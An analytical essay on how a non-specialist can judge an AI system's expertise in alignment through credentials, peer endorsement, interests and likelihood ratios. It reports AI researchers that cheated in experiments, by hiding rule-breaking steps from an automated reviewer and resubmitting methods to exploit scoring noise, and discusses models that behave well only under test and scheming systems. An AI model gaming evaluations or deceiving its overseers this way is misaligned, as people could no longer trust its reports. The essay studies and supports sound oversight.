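# Credentials, peer endorsement and stated interests as evidence of an AI system's expertise in alignment

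## How a non-specialist chooses between disputing experts

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AI systems now do part of this research by proposing training methods, running experiments and reporting whether a model has become safer. Most of the people who must act on these reports, such as board members, regulators and funders, cannot check the reasoning, so they look at indirect signs of expertise. They can ask whether the system has credentials (certificates, test results, publications or official designations offered as proof of competence), whether other experts, human or AI, agree with it, and whether anyone behind the report gains if people believe it.

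In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes up a more specific case, in which two putative experts contradict each other in front of a novice. She has no opinions in their field, or too little confidence in her opinions to use them, and she lacks the time, money or ability to learn the field before she has to decide. So she cannot check their claims against her own beliefs about the subject, as a scientist could with a colleague's. She is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether any such checks exist for intellectual expertise.

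In this invented case, the experts are AI systems. System A reports that a new training method has removed deception from the successor model that A's developer hopes to release. Its evidence is a test in which the older model often lied under pressure and the successor rarely did. System B, from another developer, replies that the test cannot show this, because a model that recognised the test and behaved well only during it would get the same score. A board member at A's developer must decide how far to rely on A. She is the novice, and A is the candidate, whose expertise she has to judge.

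Goldman listed five sources of evidence for someone in her position:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- the agreement of further experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the two experts by people who judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases on the question
- their past track records

The board member can check only part of the arguments A and B give. Goldman calls an expert's statements exoteric if a novice can establish their truth herself, and esoteric if they belong to the field and she cannot. "The successor lied in 2 of 100 test conversations" is close to exoteric, since the board member could have someone count. "A model that scores this well will not deceive people once it is in use" is esoteric, and it is the statement A and B disagree about. The board member is also badly placed to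 judge how strongly the count supports that conclusion.

Goldman thought that a non-specialist could still learn something from the debate itself. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warned that a quick and smooth reply may only be polish. Thomas Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, gives this evidence almost no weight, because a quack can raise objections and answer questions as fluently as a competent person, and only an expert can tell which objections are good. Grundmann's doubt looks even stronger for AI systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards looking correct to human judges, whether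 or not it is.

Goldman put more hope in track records. Some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, few people could work out whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it is. A novice who sees someone get such predictions right repeatedly, especially when there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses, has good reason to consider her an expert. The novice can then extend that trust to people she trained and others she vouches for. Grundmann accepts the idea but limits it to fields that make predictions, and even in those fields, many predictions are confirmed in laboratories, with results that outsiders cannot interpret.

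The other three sources depend on someone else's judgement or on the expert's circumstances. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since a certifying body passes candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts it considers basic. Agreement can be weak evidence, because if a guru's followers all repeat what he says, their number adds nothing to it (Goldman gives a short proof of when a second opinion does add evidence). Grundmann also finds the appeal to agreement circular, since only experts' agreement counts and the novice must already know who the experts are. His solution is to trust science as an institution that selects its members through training, competition and criticism, and then look for consensus among them. An AI system has probably not been through an equivalent selection process.

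Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Grundmann says that bias or a vested interest counts against an expert, but that its absence does not make anyone an expert, because plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject.

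### Why alignment claims are hard to check

How much the board member needs these substitutes depends on what kind of claim A has made. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, a single quantitative score is enough to judge progress. In "normal science", researchers also have to interpret results and choose the next experiment, but they can keep correcting their views through experiments, and in places they can use formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, neither experiment nor proof is available by the time someone needs the evaluation, so people have to reach a view by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples outside alignment are philosophy and futurism.

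Alignment research includes "number go up" work, normal science and conceptual work. Reducing a measured rate of flattery is close to "number go up". Much interpretability work, which studies a model's internal computations, is normal science. Conceptual work includes working out how a model might come to deceive its makers and criticising a safety plan that nobody can yet test. Making a safety case, which argues from all the evidence that a system is safe enough to use, is also at least partly conceptual. Carlsmith thinks that people have a fairly good record of evaluating empirical science but a weak one with conceptual work, where disagreements last. Alignment researchers disagree about which of the field's existing work is any good. The boundary between conceptual and empirical work moves, since some questions about deceptive models were purely theoretical until models became capable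 enough for experiments.

Part of an AI system's expertise in alignment can already be checked against benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI researchers built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures. One was deception, defined as stating something the model privately knows to be false when pressured. Each AI researcher proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The experimenters kept one further benchmark hidden. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

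Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, including cases where an AI researcher hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer.

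This comes close to what A says it has done. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues used one Claude model to train an unfinished version of another, and brought it near the released model's alignment scores. They caution that they treated and measured only the ten failures, so the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. They chose widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly show, and they had several benchmarks for scoring each one. A board member could have someone repeat the test behind a claim such as "the deception score fell, including on a hidden benchmark". But A reports that deception is gone, and B disputes the step from the score to that conclusion.

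Bowkis and colleagues explain why further testing does not easily close the gap. Researchers who make models more capable can train a model, measure it, adjust and repeat, because the property they want to improve is usually easy to measure. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model in real use will take a harmful action against its makers' intentions, and they cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, readings of the model's internal states and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what these imply about the model's behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues class the judgement about proxies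 as hard to supervise, by which they mean that human opinion about the right answer is systematically flawed.

Other sciences have had bad judgement too, and mostly recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an aether carried light until the Michelson and Morley experiments of 1887, and then Einstein's work in 1905, led them to give it up. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment can lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. This makes track records, Goldman's best source of evidence, less useful. A track record builds up as esoteric statements, which only specialists can judge, become exoteric, meaning that non-specialists can check them. The statement "this model will not deceive people in use" becomes exoteric, if it ever does, only after the board has voted, and possibly through the harm itself.

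Carlsmith is more hopeful about the longer run. He thinks AI systems that do empirical alignment research well could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual work. He also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and expects the process to matter more as outputs become harder to judge. A novice who asks about credentials, endorsers and interests is crudely evaluating the process. She falls back on them because A's argument depends on an esoteric step and A has few settled results on similar questions.

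### What deferring to an AI system would require

Deferring to a candidate means acting on its judgement without being able to check it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers the extreme case, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. It also allows for partial deference, where people rely on AI systems for some tasks and keep control of others.

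The first condition in the post is that the systems are not scheming, meaning they are not covertly pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate. They must also be broadly aligned, meaning they keep trying to do what people want on long, open-ended tasks where nobody can check the result. Their abilities must include doing messy conceptual work, anticipating safety problems, and making strategic decisions in areas with poor feedback. They also need good epistemics, meaning sound habits of forming and revising beliefs even when no experiment will correct them. Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable target is the level of top human experts in safety research, sustained over the equivalent of years of work.

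The post mostly rejects some critics' objection that human safety researchers disagree too much for anyone to know what good epistemics are. It argues that several thoughtful researchers who disagree widely would each be good enough to reduce the risk to a moderately low level, though mistakes could make the work several times slower.

The post's main proposal for checking whether a system meets the conditions is behavioural testing, which means giving the system tasks and watching what it does. According to the post, such tests will probably help developers improve a system but probably won't give high assurance. The tests have to support conclusions about work that people could not have checked, at a scale that is impractical to try even once. If the judges are human, developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes may end up with one that reproduces the judges' errors. Checking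 a project equivalent to several years of work may take people many months or longer. The plan also depends on developers having ruled out scheming by some other means, because a scheming system could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

The post suggests that developers could do better by testing a system in a field where people can check the answers, or by asking it to reproduce unpublished conceptual research. They could also deliberately weaken supervision during training and measure how much worse the system then behaves on harder tasks. All of this would take skilled people a lot of time, and the post predicts that it would go badly if developers had only a few months.

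The board member's decision is much smaller, since she would defer only partly and on one question, but the same conditions apply. A must not be misleading her, must try to get the answer right where she cannot check, and must be good at judging what a test implies.

### The hypothesis and the likelihood ratio

She is judging the hypothesis that A is reliable on questions about whether test results justify a conclusion about how a model will behave outside the test. Reliable means that A's stated answers to such questions are usually right, so a system that knew the answer but misreported it would not count.

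This is a different hypothesis from "the successor no longer deceives". A could be reliable but wrong this time, or unreliable but right by luck. B could be right that the test shows nothing even if the successor is honest. The wording also limits the relevance of evidence from easier questions. A may have an excellent record of finding training methods that raise benchmark scores, but that record is relevant only to the extent that skill at raising scores correlates with skill at judging what they mean.

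To say how much a piece of evidence should move her, she needs the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence $E$ and hypothesis $H$,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

and the odds on $H$ after seeing $E$ are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

A homeowner wants to know whether an electrician is competent. If 90% of competent electricians and 30% of incompetent ones hold a certain certificate, learning that this electrician holds it should multiply her odds that the electrician is competent by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Even odds would become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would become odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. A missing certificate would be stronger evidence of incompetence than a certificate is of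 competence, because it would multiply her odds by 0.1/0.7, dividing them by seven. If 90% of incompetent electricians also held the certificate, the ratio would be 1 and holding it should not change her estimate, however hard the examination looked.

The same calculation applies to anything offered in support of A. The board member can probably make a fair guess at the top of the fraction, because a reliable system would very likely pass its evaluations and win the approval of other systems. The bottom is harder to estimate, because she would need to know how often a system that is unreliable on these questions does the same.

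## What an AI system's credentials certify

Suppose A's developer gives the board member a page of A's credentials. A has high scores on two coding benchmarks, a conference has accepted one of its papers, the developer calls it a research intern, and one of A's earlier projects lowered a small model's deception score.

If a credential is a form of agreement, as Goldman holds, the board member can rely on it no more than she can rely on the people who issued it. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about the field and the skill to use them to answer new questions. A credential can give an expert's reputation to someone who has neither the beliefs nor the skill.

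Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which researchers want answered, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone can know the literature thoroughly and still be mostly wrong on the primary questions, which include the one A and B disagree about. Written examinations tend to test secondary questions, because examiners need answers they agree on. A language model trained on a field's papers should therefore do well on such examinations.

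### Why human credentials are informative

A credential is useful only if incompetent people rarely get it. In the human professions, the time and money that training requires keep many of them out. A medical degree takes years, so a person with little aptitude will probably fail or give up. Few people could try ten times, but an AI developer can have its systems attempt a credential many times.

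An accepted paper is weaker evidence of an AI system's expertise when the developer chooses which results to report. Goldman notes that since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, American judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony may consider peer review and publication. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Suppose a conference would accept 40% of a good system's papers and 10% of a poor system's. One acceptance from one submission has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the developer submits 20 papers and reports only that at least one was accepted, a good system is almost certain to get an acceptance and a poor one has an 88% chance (treating the decisions as independent), so the ratio falls to about 1.1.

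AI systems sometimes use the same tactic. In 26 of the 39 runs that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, the AI system had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise in the scoring would raise its score.

Human professions also rely on supervised practice. A trainee doctor treats patients for years while senior doctors watch, and some of those patients have problems that no examiner thought to include in a test. AI systems get much shorter trials. Kirgis and colleagues gave their AI agents six days, which they say is longer than most evaluations of automated AI research. One advantage of testing AI is that testers can run the same system many times on identical cases and read a log of what it did.

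A certifier also has a reputation to protect. If a medical school passes bad doctors, complaints from their patients will eventually reach it. A conference reviewer who passes a bad paper risks much less, and Kirgis and colleagues describe how erratic the resulting decisions are. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The two figures are compatible because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and 12 or 13 of those are the same, they disagree on about 25.

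### Who certifies the certifiers?

The board member needs some reason to trust whoever issued a credential, and if that reason is another credential, she has to ask who issued that one. In most professions, she can eventually rely on something she can see for herself. For example, electricians are certified by other electricians, but anyone can see whether the lights work. Without a check like that, a group can keep certifying its own members indefinitely. Grundmann gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality, because nobody can judge it from the shape of a skull. A school of phrenology could have set hard examinations and marked them strictly without making its graduates any better at judging character.

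Parts of alignment research have firmer standards than that. But on disputed conceptual questions, a certifier has to take a side to set a standard. A panel that considers behavioural tests strong evidence might approve of A's reasoning about deception, while a panel that shares B's worry would reject it. The board member would then have to choose between panels, just as she already had to choose between A and B.

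She can partly address this problem. She can ask whether the certifier reaches the same verdict twice, as NeurIPS tested with its own reviews. But evaluators can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as phrenologists could have. A certifier can also test A on cases where the answer is already known. For instance, it could train a model to behave well only during tests and see whether A notices. Someone would still have to judge whether skill at spotting planted flaws carries over to flaws that nobody planted.

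Certification is difficult even in software engineering, where anyone can test an answer by running it. SWE-bench is a set of real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. Some of the original tests rejected correct answers, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that many of the 500 were still faulty, and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, it audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

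The board member can ask five questions about each credential to help her estimate how easily an unreliable system could have earned it, though they won't end the regress.

### Who issued the credential?

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it was plausible the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had one. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, defined the title and awarded it to its own product.

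According to OpenAI data reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. In the same data, the median researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000. These figures measure how much work people hand to agents. They don't show how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, or how often the agents' results are right.

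Heavy use is still some evidence of quality, since researchers would presumably stop delegating to agents that wasted their time. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But he works for the developer, and researchers are most likely to notice an agent's mistakes on work they can check. When OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by phase of research, high-level planning was rare. The title covers well-defined tasks under human direction, which don't include deciding whether a test shows that deception is gone. Even if OpenAI's measurements are accurate, the title would barely change the board member's estimate of a system like A.

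An outside issuer would remove the self-interest but might repeat other mistakes. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results on SWE-bench Pro while checking its own set-up for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the results accurately, but it couldn't show whether the tasks were sound, because the Center ran the same tasks.

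### What was tested?

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified by having at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score roughly 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to separate a very good model from a slightly better one.

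SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's review, which combined AI agents with a human researcher's final judgement, found 200 (27.4%) broken. A separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. By OpenAI's lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so tasks that OpenAI considers broken must account for at least about 7.7 percentage points of that score. Some of those passes may have been undeserved. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets an incomplete fix pass. A model might also have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task left out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds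 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

A test that rejects correct work lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and one that accepts incomplete work raises the denominator, so either fault pulls the ratio towards 1. The audited benchmarks test coding, so neither gives the board member much evidence about A's judgement on alignment. But the audits suggest that a benchmark of that judgement would have faults too, and these would be harder to settle. OpenAI's engineers could compare a hidden test with the task and agree that the test was wrong, whereas alignment researchers would disagree about the correct answer to a question like the one dividing A and B.

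### Could the system have been trained for the test?

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so it also looked for signs that models had already seen SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

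Grundmann gives a human example of this. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but a friend who is a world-famous mathematician immediately answers any question he asks. Max's answers are almost always right, but he still isn't an expert, because he can't do the mathematics himself. A model that reproduces a memorized fix is in the same position, except that it has no outside source of answers to new problems.

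A developer can train a system for a test without leaked answers, by practising on similar questions or keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose 90% of reliable systems and 10% of unreliable ones pass a test of judgement about alignment evidence, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. If developers train for the test and 60% of unreliable systems pass, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The board member often won't know whether developers trained for the test, and then she has to average over the two possibilities. The table assumes that she began with a 20% probability that A is reliable, that reliable systems pass 90% of the time in either case, and that developers of reliable and unreliable systems are equally likely to train for the test.

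| Chance that the developer trained for the test | Unreliable systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that A is reliable after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 10% | 15% | 6 | 60% |
| 50% | 35% | 2.6 | 39% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

So a one-in-ten suspicion that the developer trained for the test is enough to cut the ratio from 9 to 6. Failing is still informative even when she is sure the developer did. In that case, 10% of reliable systems and 40% of unreliable ones fail, so a failure divides her odds that the system is reliable by four and lowers the probability from 20% to about 6%.

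The best protection is a test that the system and its trainers couldn't prepare for. Chen and colleagues told their AI researchers which benchmarks would be used to score their methods, but showed them no test examples and never mentioned the hidden benchmark. They used several benchmarks for each failure because an AI researcher's gains did not generalise when it worked against only one. Even so, in 10 of the 39 flagged runs, the AI researcher built training data that copied a benchmark's format. For A's earlier project, the board member should ask whether there was a benchmark A didn't know about, and who kept it from A.

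### Was this version tested?

The developer may have retrained A since its last test, whereas a doctor who passed her examinations last year is still the same person. A model's performance also depends on its settings and tools. Kirgis and colleagues first tried Claude Opus 4.8 with its extended reasoning switched off, and the papers it wrote were too poor to send to the expert graders. With reasoning switched on, the same model reviewed the literature and wrote noticeably better, though it still failed in many of the same ways.

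In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five AI researchers worked in parallel, read a shared survey of the literature and posted their results to a common forum. Removing the forum reduced the share of the possible improvement on flattery that they achieved from 23.3% to 17.1%. In another comparison, removing the literature survey reduced that share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, so they call these results only suggestive. If the results hold up, the performance was partly due to the forum and the survey. A board member who questions the same model in an ordinary chat window is using it without either, so she isn't consulting the system that was tested.

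Bad results also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models, and a failure by A's predecessor would be only modest evidence against A. She needs to know the exact version tested, its settings and tools, the test date, and what the developer has changed since.

### Does the test reach conceptual alignment work?

The project on deception is the closest thing on A's page to the work she needs A to do. Chen and colleagues have the best published evidence of this kind, and some of it is impressive. In their trial, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples to bring an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version scored 72%. Giving the AI researchers a human expert's idea to start from made no difference to their results.

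The comparison with human researchers is weaker than it sounds. The scoring multiplied the gains across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve just one of them scored zero overall. An AI researcher could see that result and try again, while the humans had only one attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

People also made most of the conceptual decisions. They picked the ten failures, chose the benchmarks for each and set the rules. AI monitors enforced the rules, but one monitor was Opus 4.8 itself, and AI graders may favour models from their own family. Within those limits, the AI researchers mostly followed the existing literature. On flattery, 98% of their methods were variants of one published approach. The study is good evidence that a system can find training methods that improve a given alignment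 score. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that an AI researcher has no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark yet.

That limit matters because of the kind of mistake the board member is worried about. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a project that is known to have failed to find a way of aligning the next model from one whose safety assessment looks convincing but contains errors that nobody has caught. An AI system with a high benchmark score could still produce the second kind of result.

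Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to judgement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. One paper, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each paper, one of its authors graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

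The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected, but they misinterpreted their results. On the second question, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". B accuses A of the same kind of mistake, drawing a general conclusion from too narrow a test.

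The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

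Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures. Both questions were about empirical machine learning, so the study is only indirect evidence about conceptual alignment work. It does show that an AI system can be good at engineering without having good research judgement, and the board member should allow for that when she reads A's coding scores.

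Suppose 95% of systems that are reliable on her question have strong engineering skills, as do 50% of unreliable ones. Suppose also that 90% of systems with those skills pass a coding test, as do 10% of systems without them. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9 as evidence of engineering skill. But 86% of the systems that are reliable on her question would pass, as would 50% of the unreliable ones, so even if the test is sound and nobody trained for it, the likelihood ratio for reliability on that question is only about 1.7.

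She could get better evidence by having someone repeat Kirgis and colleagues' study design with an unpublished piece of conceptual alignment work, such as an argument about what honesty tests can establish. Researchers disagree about such work, so she would want graders from both sides of the dispute. An unreliable system would probably have more trouble satisfying both sides than earning anything on A's page.

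## When a second endorsement adds evidence

A's developer now tells the board member that two more AI systems, X and Y, have read A's report and agree that the successor no longer deceives. X's endorsement has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. How much Y's endorsement adds depends on what Y would have done if X had been wrong. If Y would have made the same mistake, its endorsement adds nothing, even if Y is exactly as accurate as X.

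Goldman showed this with a short calculation. Let $H$ be the claim that A's conclusion is right, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two endorsements. (The same calculation works if the two systems vouch for A's reliability instead.) The probability that both endorse is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X has. Applying this to the top and bottom of the likelihood ratio gives

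$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio for X's endorsement alone. The second, Y's factor, measures how much evidence the board member gains by also hearing from Y. To estimate it, she supposes that X has endorsed the conclusion and asks how likely Y is to endorse it too if it is true, and how likely if it is false.

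Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes and are intellectually "merely his clones". If X is the guru and Y is a follower, Y is certain to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so Y's factor is 1 and Y's endorsement adds no evidence. The same is true of every other follower. Goldman was arguing against a model by Lehrer and Wagner, which gives some positive weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. The followers are as accurate as the guru, so if he is better than a random guess, the model gives each of them weight too.

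This can happen even if Y doesn't always agree with X. Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is just as likely to follow X into a false belief as into a true one. Whether that probability is 80% or 40%, it cancels because it is both the numerator and the denominator of Y's factor.

Suppose X endorses a true conclusion with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3, and the board member initially thinks A's conclusion has a 20% probability of being right. X's endorsement alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.67 and raises that probability to 40%. The table shows how the probability changes when Y endorses the conclusion too.

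| Y's relation to X | Y agrees if the conclusion is true | Y agrees if it is false | Joint ratio | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind copy | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 40% |
| Partly dependent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Conditionally independent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 64% |

Conditional independence means that if she already knew whether the conclusion was true, learning X's verdict wouldn't help her predict Y's. Y's individual accuracy could be the same as X's in every row, with each endorsing 80% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. So a developer who reports that each endorser did well on a test has not told her which row applies.

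Unlike agreement, disagreement can be stronger evidence when it comes from a partly dependent Y. If such a Y rejects a conclusion that X endorsed, the factor is 0.1/0.4, which divides her odds by 4. An independent Y's rejection divides them by only 3.5. She should therefore take a close relative's disagreement with A at least as seriously as a stranger's.

### Copies that never communicate

A developer might say that X and Y ran in separate sessions and never saw each other's answers. An example in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* fits this case better than the guru example does. Millions of people, perhaps without any contact with one another, use the same method to tell a chicken's sex from its strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. If they all say that a chicken is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, the same as if she had heard from only one of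 them. Although nobody copied anyone, the other reports add no evidence because they all come from the same method.

Barnett's test is whether the onlooker could have predicted one person's verdict from the other's. If she could have been certain of it, the second verdict adds nothing. Frequent agreement doesn't prove this kind of dependence, because accurate judges often agree simply by being right. Two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither has influenced the other.

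Copies of a language model are less predictable than the chicken-sexers. A model usually generates its words partly at random, so two runs on the same report may reach different verdicts, but this doesn't make the verdicts independent. In another of Barnett's examples, a student called Chad rolls a die before answering an exam question. He copies his neighbour Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is usually right if Beth is, and nobody can be sure that they will agree, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing more about the exam question from Chad's, only whether he rolled a six.

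A second endorsement from another run of the same model helps show what the model's usual verdict is, but no number of runs will correct a mistake in that verdict. Suppose the model's usual verdict on a report is an endorsement with probability 0.8 if the conclusion is true and 0.3 if it is false, and that each run independently gives the usual verdict 90% of the time. One endorsement is then about 2.2 times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. For two endorsements the ratio is 2.6, and for three it is 2.66. More endorsements can't raise it above 2.67, the ratio for the usual verdict itself.

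*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) discusses a similar result about measuring devices. Repeated readings that agree are evidence that the device isn't just producing noise. If its reliability is in doubt, a second reading from the same device can be stronger evidence than one from a different device. Similarly, consistent verdicts from an AI reviewer would be evidence that it isn't guessing, but they couldn't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

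### The ceiling on unanimous approval

Suppose now that the endorsers have a shared flaw, a common defect that can make the whole group approve whether or not approval is deserved. Perhaps their training left them all too ready to treat a good score on an honesty test as proof of honesty. Let $s$ be a probability such that, if A's conclusion is false, the whole group still approves with probability at least $s$. If the conclusion is true, the probability of unanimous approval can't be more than 1. So

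$$\text{likelihood ratio of unanimous approval} \leq \frac{1}{s}$$

This limit doesn't depend on the number of endorsers. If $s$ is 0.2, the ratio is at most 5, so endorsements can raise the board member's probability from 20% to at most 56%. The limit applies even if she isn't sure that the flaw exists. If there is a 25% chance that it exists, and an 80% chance that it would then lead every endorser to accept a false conclusion, $s$ is 0.2.

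The table compares groups in which every member approves. In the second column, the endorsers are independent and have X's rates of 0.8 and 0.3. In the third, each has the same two rates, but there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw makes everyone approve, whether the conclusion is true or false. Otherwise, they judge independently and approve 75% of true conclusions and 12.5% of false ones. In the last column, the only change is that the endorsers never reject a true conclusion.

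| Endorsers, all approving | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a shared flaw | Ratio with a shared flaw, if they never reject a true conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 135 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | about 18,000 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The last column shows the effect of the ceiling. In the third column, the evidence gets weaker after the second endorser. Ten reviewers who each approve a true conclusion 75% of the time would all approve it only about 6% of the time, so when all ten do, the flaw is the more likely explanation. In this model, a single rejection would rule out the flaw, and the other nine approvals would then be very strong evidence. Real flaws are probably less all-or-nothing, so the effect would be smaller, but the board member still has some reason to treat unanimous approval as weaker evidence than nearly unanimous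 approval.

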